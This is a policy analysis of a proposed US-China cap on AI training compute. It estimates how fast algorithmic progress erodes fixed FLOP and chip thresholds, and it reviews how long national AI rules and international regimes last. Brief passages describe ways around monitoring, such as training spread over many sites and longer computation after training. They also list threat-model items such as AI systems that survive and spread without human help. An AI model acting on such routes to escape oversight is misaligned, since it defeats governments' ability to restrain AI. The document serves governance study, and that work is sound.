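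- **Banned training.** Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For models that already exist, further training may not exceed 10^23.
- **Monitored training.** Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, no approval is necessary.
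- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research.** The agreement restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training over unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use a FLOP count as a substitute. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. They describe all their numbers as best guesses.

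The limit on unmonitored chips backs up the cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at a good speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do training that needs no approval, but would be impractical for reaching the banned level. A stricter chip limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100, so even the proposed limit of 16 would be hard to enforce.

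### What a fixed cap allows after a few years

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run achieves what would have taken *g*^*t* times as many operations at the start. Researchers call this larger number of operations effective compute. A fixed cap permits 100 times as much effective compute after ln(100)/ln(*g*) years as it did at the start.

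If training efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3), it improves a hundredfold in 4.2 years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would still be legal, but it would produce a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP when the agreement began. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP by then and tighten the chip rule at the same pace, from 16 chips to one in 2.5 years.

After 4.2 years, the monitoring threshold would have fallen from 10^22 FLOP to 10^20, which a single H100 can perform in a little over a day. Sixteen H100s could reach the banned level in a week, and one could reach it in about four months. Monitoring that at first covered industrial facilities would then extend to equipment that fits under a desk.

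### Where the estimates of *g* come from

The usual figure of 3 is a rounded version of a result from the research institute Epoch AI and MIT. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of a standard text. This error, *L*, falls in a fairly regular way as the number of adjustable values in the model (*N*) and the amount of training data (*D*) increase:

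*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Ho and colleagues represented progress by letting the effective values of *N* and *D* grow by a constant percentage each year, as if a newer model were larger and trained on more data than it really was. They then looked for the growth rates that best fitted the results. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two rates together give the growth of effective compute.

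*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the fast end, the effective compute permitted by a fixed cap grows by a factor *g* of 5.3 a year and reaches 100 times its initial level after 2.8 years. At the slow end, *g* is 1.8 and this takes nearly 8 years. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out later improvements, such as training a model to reason before it answers, so total progress may well be faster.

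AI tests quickly become too easy to be informative, and a newer method addresses this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50% on it. They derived rates of efficiency improvement from the scale that were "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work". They acknowledge that no single number really captures what a model can do, though theirs predicts scores fairly well on tests with plenty of data. In the table below, a *g* of 6 represents a rate somewhat above the older estimate.

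The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that used compute most efficiently for their time, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Time until a fixed cap permits 100 times the effective compute | Time until the 16-chip limit must fall to one chip |
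|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

There are good reasons to doubt the bottom rows. One reader, commenting on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, found it believable that the training compute needed to reach a given test score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the progress in methods. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training, and developers may have tuned them for such tests. Many newer models also do more computation when they answer, which isn't included in a count of training operations.

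Other estimates are closer to the top row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several, including a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. Their agreement is not very reassuring, since one of them is openly a guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. If the true *g* were 30 rather than 3, the 4.2 years would shrink to 1.4.

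### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress helps a leading developer reach a capability that no model has had. Catching up is probably easier, because a follower knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and may be able to train on the output of the leader's model.

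Which rate matters depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025. If the cap is meant to stop more people from building equally capable models, catch-up progress is the right measure, and at MIRI's rates a cap could fail within two years. If it is meant to prevent superintelligence, a lower rate is the better guide, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence for others to catch up with.

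The high and low estimates could also each hold in turn. When a cap took effect, developers could apply several years' worth of known methods to smaller models and learn from stronger existing models. Legal models might therefore improve very fast at first, then slow down as they approached the best that anyone had built before the cap. On that view, the high estimates apply to how soon a cap stops holding capability below the level of its starting year, and the low ones to how fast legal models would improve after that.

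### Would progress slow down under a cap?

All these rates come from a period when developers were also greatly increasing their use of compute, and a cap would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think progress would then slow. The researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, ran experiments on a range of innovations and found that the biggest gains depend on the scale of training. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the efficiency gain (measured logarithmically) came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. A better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the rest. But at around 10^15 FLOP, tiny by current standards, all the tested innovations together made training only about 8 times more efficient.

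*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests that what looks like a long series of clever improvements may come largely from growth in compute, as developers kept moving to larger training runs, where known methods help more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the transformer's advantage at 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale, and finds support for the idea that some advances only help when developers scale them up. If this is right, freezing the size of training runs would remove a good part of the yearly gain.

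A cap might also slow discovery, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The draft agreement allows only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so nobody could legally test a new method at the scale where its benefits might appear.

However, relying on this would be risky. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a billion times larger than the smallest runs in the MIT comparison, which leaves plenty of room below it for methods that need scale. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and people can improve data without large training runs.

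Progress is also uneven. The MIT researchers describe long periods of small refinements and rare changes of design. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of average progress at once. A coalition that cut its cap to a third of the previous level every year would be stricter than necessary for long stretches, then fall about two years behind after the next such invention.

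AI systems could also take over the research. The cap applies to training, while an AI system that designs better algorithms only has to run. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to make much difference to the research. Less than a year later, Barnett's *The Closing Window* (June 2026) listed the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all. Restrictions on human researchers would do little to stop this automation.

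### Cheaper chips, longer thinking and scattered training

The draft agreement limits computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so better chips don't directly loosen the limit. A chip twice as fast as an H100 uses twice as much of the allowance. But more efficient chips make the limit harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues note that a data centre using them draws less electricity for the same work and is therefore easier to hide, which is one reason their agreement restricts chip design.

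Falling hardware prices also weaken compute limits. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power halves in price every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, and that *g* is 3. After 4.2 years, hardware costing about $1,200 could match what $500,000 worth of chips could do at the start. The price would have fallen from one that excludes nearly all private individuals to one that excludes very few.

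Developers can also get more out of a model after training it, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. This computation doesn't count towards a training cap, so a developer who can't train a larger model could run a permitted one for longer and perhaps reach the same result. Barnett thinks governments may then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. If dangerous results take a lot of computation, only large clusters could produce them, and those would already be under inspection. If they take little, the problem is much worse, because a cluster of only a few chips can run a frontier model, even though training it may require 10,000 or 100,000.

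Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. If a hundred clusters of the permitted size could work together with no loss of efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, instead of the two years a single cluster would need. In practice, slow connections between sites would make the run considerably slower. The draft agreement treats chips that are networked for a joint task as a single cluster, limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, and restricts research on the technique. Barnett adds that governments could lower the permitted cluster size further or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he doubts that monitoring traffic would catch a competent adversary. He also notes that both leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for training across sites.

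### Lowering the cap

The obvious response is to keep lowering the cap, which the draft agreement allows. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Inspectors would learn something about the rate of progress from the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but they would miss any advances kept secret.

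At *g* = 3, the coalition would have to cut the cap tenfold about every two years. Two governments that trusted each other enough to sign such an agreement could probably manage that. At *g* = 16 they would have to do it every ten months, and at *g* = 60 about every seven months, which leaves little time to settle disputes over the evidence.

The chip rule reaches a harder limit once the permitted cluster has shrunk to one H100, because the next step is to monitor consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable in any case. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

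Nobody knows when that would happen, and we can't calculate it. If *g* stayed at 3 for 20 years, the cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 performs in less than a third of a second. It is hard to believe that anyone will train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3 with so little compute, and the MIT finding that small models gain much less from better methods is a reason to expect the rate to drop well before then. The formula is useful for the first few years of a cap but is a poor guide to the twentieth. On the other hand, humans learn from far less data than current AI models do, which Scher and colleagues take as evidence that much more efficient algorithms exist.

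### Restricting research

MIRI proposes slowing *g* by restricting research. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for them here. Steady progress would make ever smaller clusters dangerous. A sudden advance, like the transformer, might come without warning. And somebody might develop a different approach to AI that needs far less compute, and a compute cap would not protect against it.

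By the same formula, such restrictions would have to keep *g* at or below 1.26, an improvement of 26% a year, for a fixed cap to permit no more than 100 times the initial effective compute after 20 years. Compared with *g* = 3, researchers' progress (again on a logarithmic scale) would have to fall by about four-fifths. To stay within the same 100-fold limit for a century, *g* could be no more than 1.05.

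| Yearly fall in compute needed once research limits apply (*g*) | Time until a fixed cap permits 100 times the effective compute |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years |
| 1.26 | 20 years |
| 1.05 | 94 years |

Even partial success would therefore help a lot, because halving the logarithmic rate would double the life of the cap. The cap would also need to be lowered less often. With a *g* of 1.26, a tenfold cut once a decade would be enough.

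Restricting research could plausibly work because few people work at the leading edge of the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Most researchers would obey a law, and a ban on publishing and funding would probably slow the rest. But the agreement would have to separate forbidden general advances from permitted work in medicine, robotics or self-driving cars, and methods developed for one can sometimes be used for the other. It is also uncertain whether anyone could verify compliance, which would require technical work of its own. A small team with a new approach and ordinary computers would be especially hard to find.

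A compute cap would soon lose its effect without limits on research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Acting before the window closes

Research limits can't remove knowledge people already have, so a control's start date has a lasting effect. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that starts two years late permits models with 9 times as much effective compute if *g* = 3, and 256 times as much if *g* = 16.

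Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He calls five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new approaches to AI, including heavier use of compute when a model runs
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the public release or theft of such a model
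- the release of AI systems that can survive and spread without human help

All five are technical. Of the four he considers reversible, three are political, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections. He thinks governments could probably recover from the spread of untracked chips or from better distributed training, but only with difficulty.

His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes even one that could only help build a more dangerous successor. Once such a model exists, a government can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training already scatters copies over many chips. The coalition would then have to watch every cluster that could run the model, and some may be very small.

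Barnett does not claim to know where the points of no return are. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can reliably measure whether a model could start a chain of dangerous successors. Governments might recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

If no evidence can show how close the point of no return is, that argument would have supported the same advice five years ago, and a government can't use it to decide when to accept the drawbacks of a cap. Barnett's actual recommendations are more modest and therefore easier to defend. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require companies to report on their models' capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps would be useful under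 many kinds of AI policy, and he expects them to cost relatively little.

These measures protect some parts of the window much better than others. All those that act directly on AI development concern hardware, and none restricts the algorithmic research that Barnett regards as almost impossible to undo. If a government took all these steps and then waited a little over four years to impose a cap, it would know where its chips were, but at *g* = 3 it would also have to worry about clusters a hundredth of the size.

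## How long do licences and national AI rules survive?

Better algorithms can make a threshold less effective even if its text stays the same. Governments can also repeal, postpone, override or weaken a rule. Licensing is especially vulnerable to such changes because it needs a law, an agency and, for as long as it lasts, officials willing to refuse applications. No Western government has yet licensed the training or release of frontier models, so the evidence on how long a licence would last comes from milder AI rules, most of them less than three years old, and from much older institutions.

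### What a licence would require

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest detailed proposals, describes three increasingly strict ways to get developers to follow safety standards. Companies can regulate themselves, perhaps with outside certification. The government can make the standards compulsory by law and let a regulator punish violations afterwards, or it can require a licence.

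A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. To get the licence, the developer would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what people intend, let outside experts examine the model, and match the safeguards to the risk. To keep it, the developer would have to continue meeting the standards, including by repeating the assessment when new information about the model emerges.

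A development licence would apply earlier, before a large training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally long before the public sees them. Applicants might have to show that they have good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment for the planned run. American law already has similar requirements in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights, and holders of dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

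Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the most dangerous AI activities, and thought requiring them for 2023 systems could be excessive. A licensing agency would need expert staff and protection against industry capture, such as a waiting period before its officials could work for companies they had regulated. It would also have to keep updating its requirements.

### How close the law comes

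American state laws belong to the second of the three types. The law firm analysis *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a wave of state laws that require transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. None of these laws makes developers wait for government permission. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for officials to examine frontier models before release. This looks more like a deployment licence, but participation is voluntary.

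The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to complete an assessment before putting them on the market. In most cases the provider does this itself. China comes closer to a deployment licence. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing with regulators before the launch of public services that could sway opinion, although the rules mainly cover content.

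The United States has one real licensing system for AI, which covers exports. Companies need the Commerce Department's approval to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries, and this requirement has existed long enough to have a track record.

### Ten rules and their fates

The table is current as of 2 December 2026. For rules that still exist, the last column shows the number of days since they began or, for the state laws, since they were signed.

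| Rule | Began | What happened next | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | October 2022 | Commerce tightened them repeatedly, eased them in December 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026 | Over 4 years so far |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | 448 days |
| Colorado AI Act | 17 May 2024 | The state replaced it with a weaker law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect | 727 days |
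| EU AI Act | 1 August 2024 | The EU postponed the high-risk duties and added new bans | 853 days so far |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce it | 120 days |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | It stands, and the state has added laws on AI auditors | 429 days so far |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | It takes effect on 1 January 2027 | About a year so far |
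| Connecticut SB 5 | 2026 | Too new to have a record | Under a year so far |
| Illinois safety audits | 2026 | Too new to have a record | Under a year so far |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | It stands, but binds nobody | 64 days so far |

Of the nine binding rules, which exclude the voluntary accord, three have ended in practice: the executive order, the Diffusion Rule and Colorado's original act. Governments have both weakened and strengthened two others, the chip controls and the EU act. California has only added to its rules, and the remaining three laws are too new to judge. In total, governments have ended or weakened five of the nine and strengthened three, counting the chip controls and the EU act in both groups.

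AI rules seem most vulnerable just before companies must comply, because the costs are about to become real and hardly anyone has paid them yet. Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to start complying. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Colorado had already postponed its act once, and replaced it 47 days before the new starting date.

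Europe has tightened some AI rules as well as repealing and delaying others. The same amending law banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without consent and images of child abuse. Legislators were willing to get stricter about a harm that voters could see while giving companies more time to meet the broader duties.

### Four years or four days

The executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations to the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump revoked that day. The oldest had lasted four years and the newest four days, so how long each survived depended almost entirely on when Biden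 had signed it.

Some executive orders survive a change of party in the White House. The AI order had amended an April 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious hacking from abroad. When Trump reported the AI order's revocation to Congress, he noted that this emergency "remains in effect". The emergency had by then survived three changes of party, presumably because each new president wanted the sanctions powers that came with it.

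The reporting threshold has also outlasted the order that set it. California's law, a failed bill in Utah and the leading bill in Congress all use 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since October 2023, a developer can now stay under that threshold with a model that has about 30 times the effective compute of the largest model the order would have left unreported when it was written. Larger training runs have brought more of the leading models over the threshold, but it has still become a considerably weaker limit on what developers can build without reporting, even though no one has amended it.

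### A licence that changed with the licensor

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the US government has come to licensing frontier models themselves. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, and for the first time it covered model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*).

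A year later, Commerce had not formally withdrawn the Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing agency, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. Commerce said it had begun rescinding the rule, but GAO knew of no procedural step it had taken. GAO also concluded that the press release was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The Diffusion Rule had formally been in effect for 484 days at that point, but no company had been required to comply with it.

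The older chip controls have lasted much better, partly because governments kept adjusting them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the policy, lists a first package in October 2022, new performance thresholds, and then a large expansion in the companies and tools covered. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. Administrations of both parties tightened the controls fairly consistently over those two and a half years.

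The administration then reversed its position in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, and agreed to let the company sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

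By November 2026, US officials and legislators were again pushing for stricter rules. Commerce issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Members of both parties were trying to attach further restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

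A frontier AI licence would face the same problem as chip licences. Chips have required a licence throughout, but what a licence would permit has varied widely because officials who answer to the president decide. A legislature can reduce that discretion by writing the limit into law, as the proposed ban would. It then has to amend the law whenever the technology changes, which could be every couple of years for compute limits.

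### Washington against the states

Congress can also override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. A pre-emptive federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the federal standard, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules.

The first big attempt to limit state AI laws would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A White House framework followed in March 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House proposal for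 a shorter freeze, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that existing federal law overrides some state rules.

None of this had displaced a state AI law by the end of November 2026, but the pressure still had effects. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its act while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to the public and drops many of the original's safety and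 testing requirements. It is hard to say how much of this Colorado would have done anyway, but federal threats can evidently influence state law without succeeding in court.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states, as introduced in July 2026, from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed making its requirements a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican partner had not agreed to the change, and even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

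Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects even to a temporary freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The industry answers that companies need one national standard. That is a reasonable objection to fifty conflicting rulebooks, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a weak federal standard to a strong one.

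### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

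The accord's written terms overlap considerably with the standards that Anderljung and colleagues wanted a licence to enforce, but no public official can refuse approval. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

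The voluntary agreement may also face legal challenges. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow their work. A statute could protect such cooperation by authorising it, but under a voluntary agreement the signatories bear the risk themselves.

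### How long older institutions last

Political scientists have studied the survival of institutions over much longer periods. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives a slightly different figure for the same study, 251 out of 426, or 59%. Political turnover was one of the main causes, since an agency was more likely to be ended when its opponents gained power. The agencies that ended include Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on the kind of question that AI now raises.

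An older count by Herbert Kaufman suggested the opposite, finding that only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. The two results are compatible, because Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived their early years, while Lewis followed new ones from their creation. Closing an agency also doesn't always end its work. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) mentions the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which stopped being a separate agency in 1999 when the State Department absorbed its functions.

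Even constitutions, which might seem the hardest institutions to remove, tend to be short-lived. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied those written since 1789 and estimated that half are gone within about 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups helped make them, when they were detailed, and when they were fairly easy to amend.

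The next table shows these findings as yearly rates, on the simplifying assumption that the chance of ending is the same every year. The figures for Lewis's agencies also depend on the assumption that the government created them at a steady pace.

| Institutions | Chance of ending in a given year | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies already established in 1923 | 0.3% | 94% |
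| National constitutions since 1789 | 3.6% | 48% |
| US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 4.6% | 39% |
| The nine binding AI rules | 21% | 1% |

To be a reliable stopgap for 20 years, an institution would need a failure rate of no more than about 0.5% a year. Established agencies had a lower rate than this, but new agencies and constitutions had much higher ones.

The AI figure is high, but too uncertain to rely on. It is based on three endings in about 13 years of combined life, so the yearly chance of ending could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 49%. The bottom of that range is about the same as for ordinary new agencies, so we can't yet conclude from this record that AI rules are more fragile than other new institutions. Two of the three endings also followed from the same change of president, so they are not independent. The sample is also small and selective. States enacted 131 AI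 laws in 2025 alone, by an industry group's count, and the prominent ones attract the most determined opponents.

The rules that have survived so far call for equal caution. Later analysis of American agencies found that the risk of termination doesn't simply decline with age. Politicians have to learn what an agency does before they decide to close it, so a few quiet years at the start are weak evidence that it will last. Three years of data are enough to reject the idea that an AI rule will stay in place because a government has announced it, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it will still be there in year twenty.

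### What helps a rule survive

Legal form affects how long a rule lasts, though less than one might expect. A president can revoke an executive order quickly, while repealing a statute takes a majority and usually a political fight. But Colorado's act was a statute and never took effect, while the hacking emergency declared in 2015 still rests on an executive order. A statute mostly gives other protections time to develop.

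Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that depended less on government appropriations were somewhat less likely to be closed. Ministers tended to close agencies that their predecessors had set up, especially ones that attracted media attention. Meeting performance targets made no detectable difference to an agency's survival. An AI regulator could therefore do excellent work and still be vulnerable to closure by the next government.

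Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), explains why some reforms passed by the US Congress lasted and others didn't. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left the politics of taxation unchanged, and later Congresses opened new ones. A 1988 law that expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, lasted little more than a year because many of those who had to pay for it didn't think they benefited. Airline deregulation has lasted since 1978. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, new airlines formed that depended on the change, and the old ones rebuilt their businesses around it.

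Patashnik's example of a lasting reform removed a control, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to keep one. Companies that build data centres and business plans on the expectation of training models without a licence will have a strong interest in preventing a licensing requirement later. But a rule can gain defenders in the same way if auditors, insurers and compliant developers come to depend on it. This is consistent with the cluster of retreats just before deadlines, when hardly anyone depends on the rule yet.

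California's SB 53 does fairly well on these tests. It is a statute, and developers have been complying since January 2026 and can reuse most of that work in New York. The state's new process for validating AI auditors should also create a profession with an interest in keeping the rules. However, the law has no protected source of funding, and its enforcement depends on an attorney general with many other duties. Its greatest weakness is that a federal ceiling could void its main provisions, even if they were well established in California.

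The White House accord has almost none of these advantages. It has no statute, budget or regulator behind it, and many of the companies already had internal safety teams, so signing committed them to little new investment. The companies benefit if the accord persuades Congress that binding rules are unnecessary, which gives them a reason to keep it alive but weak. If it is as vulnerable to a change of president as presidential orders are, its first serious test will come when a new president takes office on 20 January 2029, 844 days after the signing. Congress may have made it redundant by then, since the FRONTIER Act already contains several of the same principles.

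## How long do international regimes last, and which ones work?

A national licence can't bind a developer in another country, and a government that restrains only its own companies may let a rival take the lead. A lasting compute cap or halt would therefore need an international regime. Political scientists have good data on how long the organisations behind such regimes survive, and rougher data on whether they achieve anything.

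### How international organisations die

Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 intergovernmental organisations with at least three members, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them lasted 20 years or less. A new organisation's expected lifespan is longer than that average, which excludes the 343 organisations that still existed. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

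States dissolved 58 of the defunct organisations outright. They merged 40 into other bodies and replaced 61 with successors, so cooperation often continued after an organisation ended. Another 48 stopped doing anything, and only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

The risk has varied a great deal from decade to decade. The last column below assumes that two such decades follow each other.

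| Decade | Share of existing organisations that ended | Chance of lasting 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 5% | 90% |
| 1990s | 18% | 67% |
| 1930s | 25% | 56% |
| 1940s | 29% | 50% |

At the 1980s death rate, an international organisation would just meet the standard for a reliable 20-year stopgap. At the 1940s rate, it would have about an even chance of surviving that long. Wars and shifts of power end these organisations, and an AI regime would be under the most strain when relations between the great powers were worst. Technical and scientific bodies did better than security organisations, which died more often than other kinds, at least if replacement by a successor doesn't count as a death, and which states seldom replaced.

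*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies only 21 major organisations dissolved since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of a regional hegemon, which often returns after reforms. This offers limited reassurance about an AI regime built around the United States and China, because either one's departure would free about half of what the regime was meant to restrain. The 561 organisations also exclude any with only two members, whereas great powers have usually limited their arms through agreements between two countries.

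### Survival without effect

An organisation can outlive its usefulness by decades. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations that aimed at freer trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she checked whether the organisation had met and whether its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from factors such as their wealth, language and distance from each other. An organisation that passed both tests counted as alive, one that met but fell short on trade was a "zombie", and an inactive one was dead.

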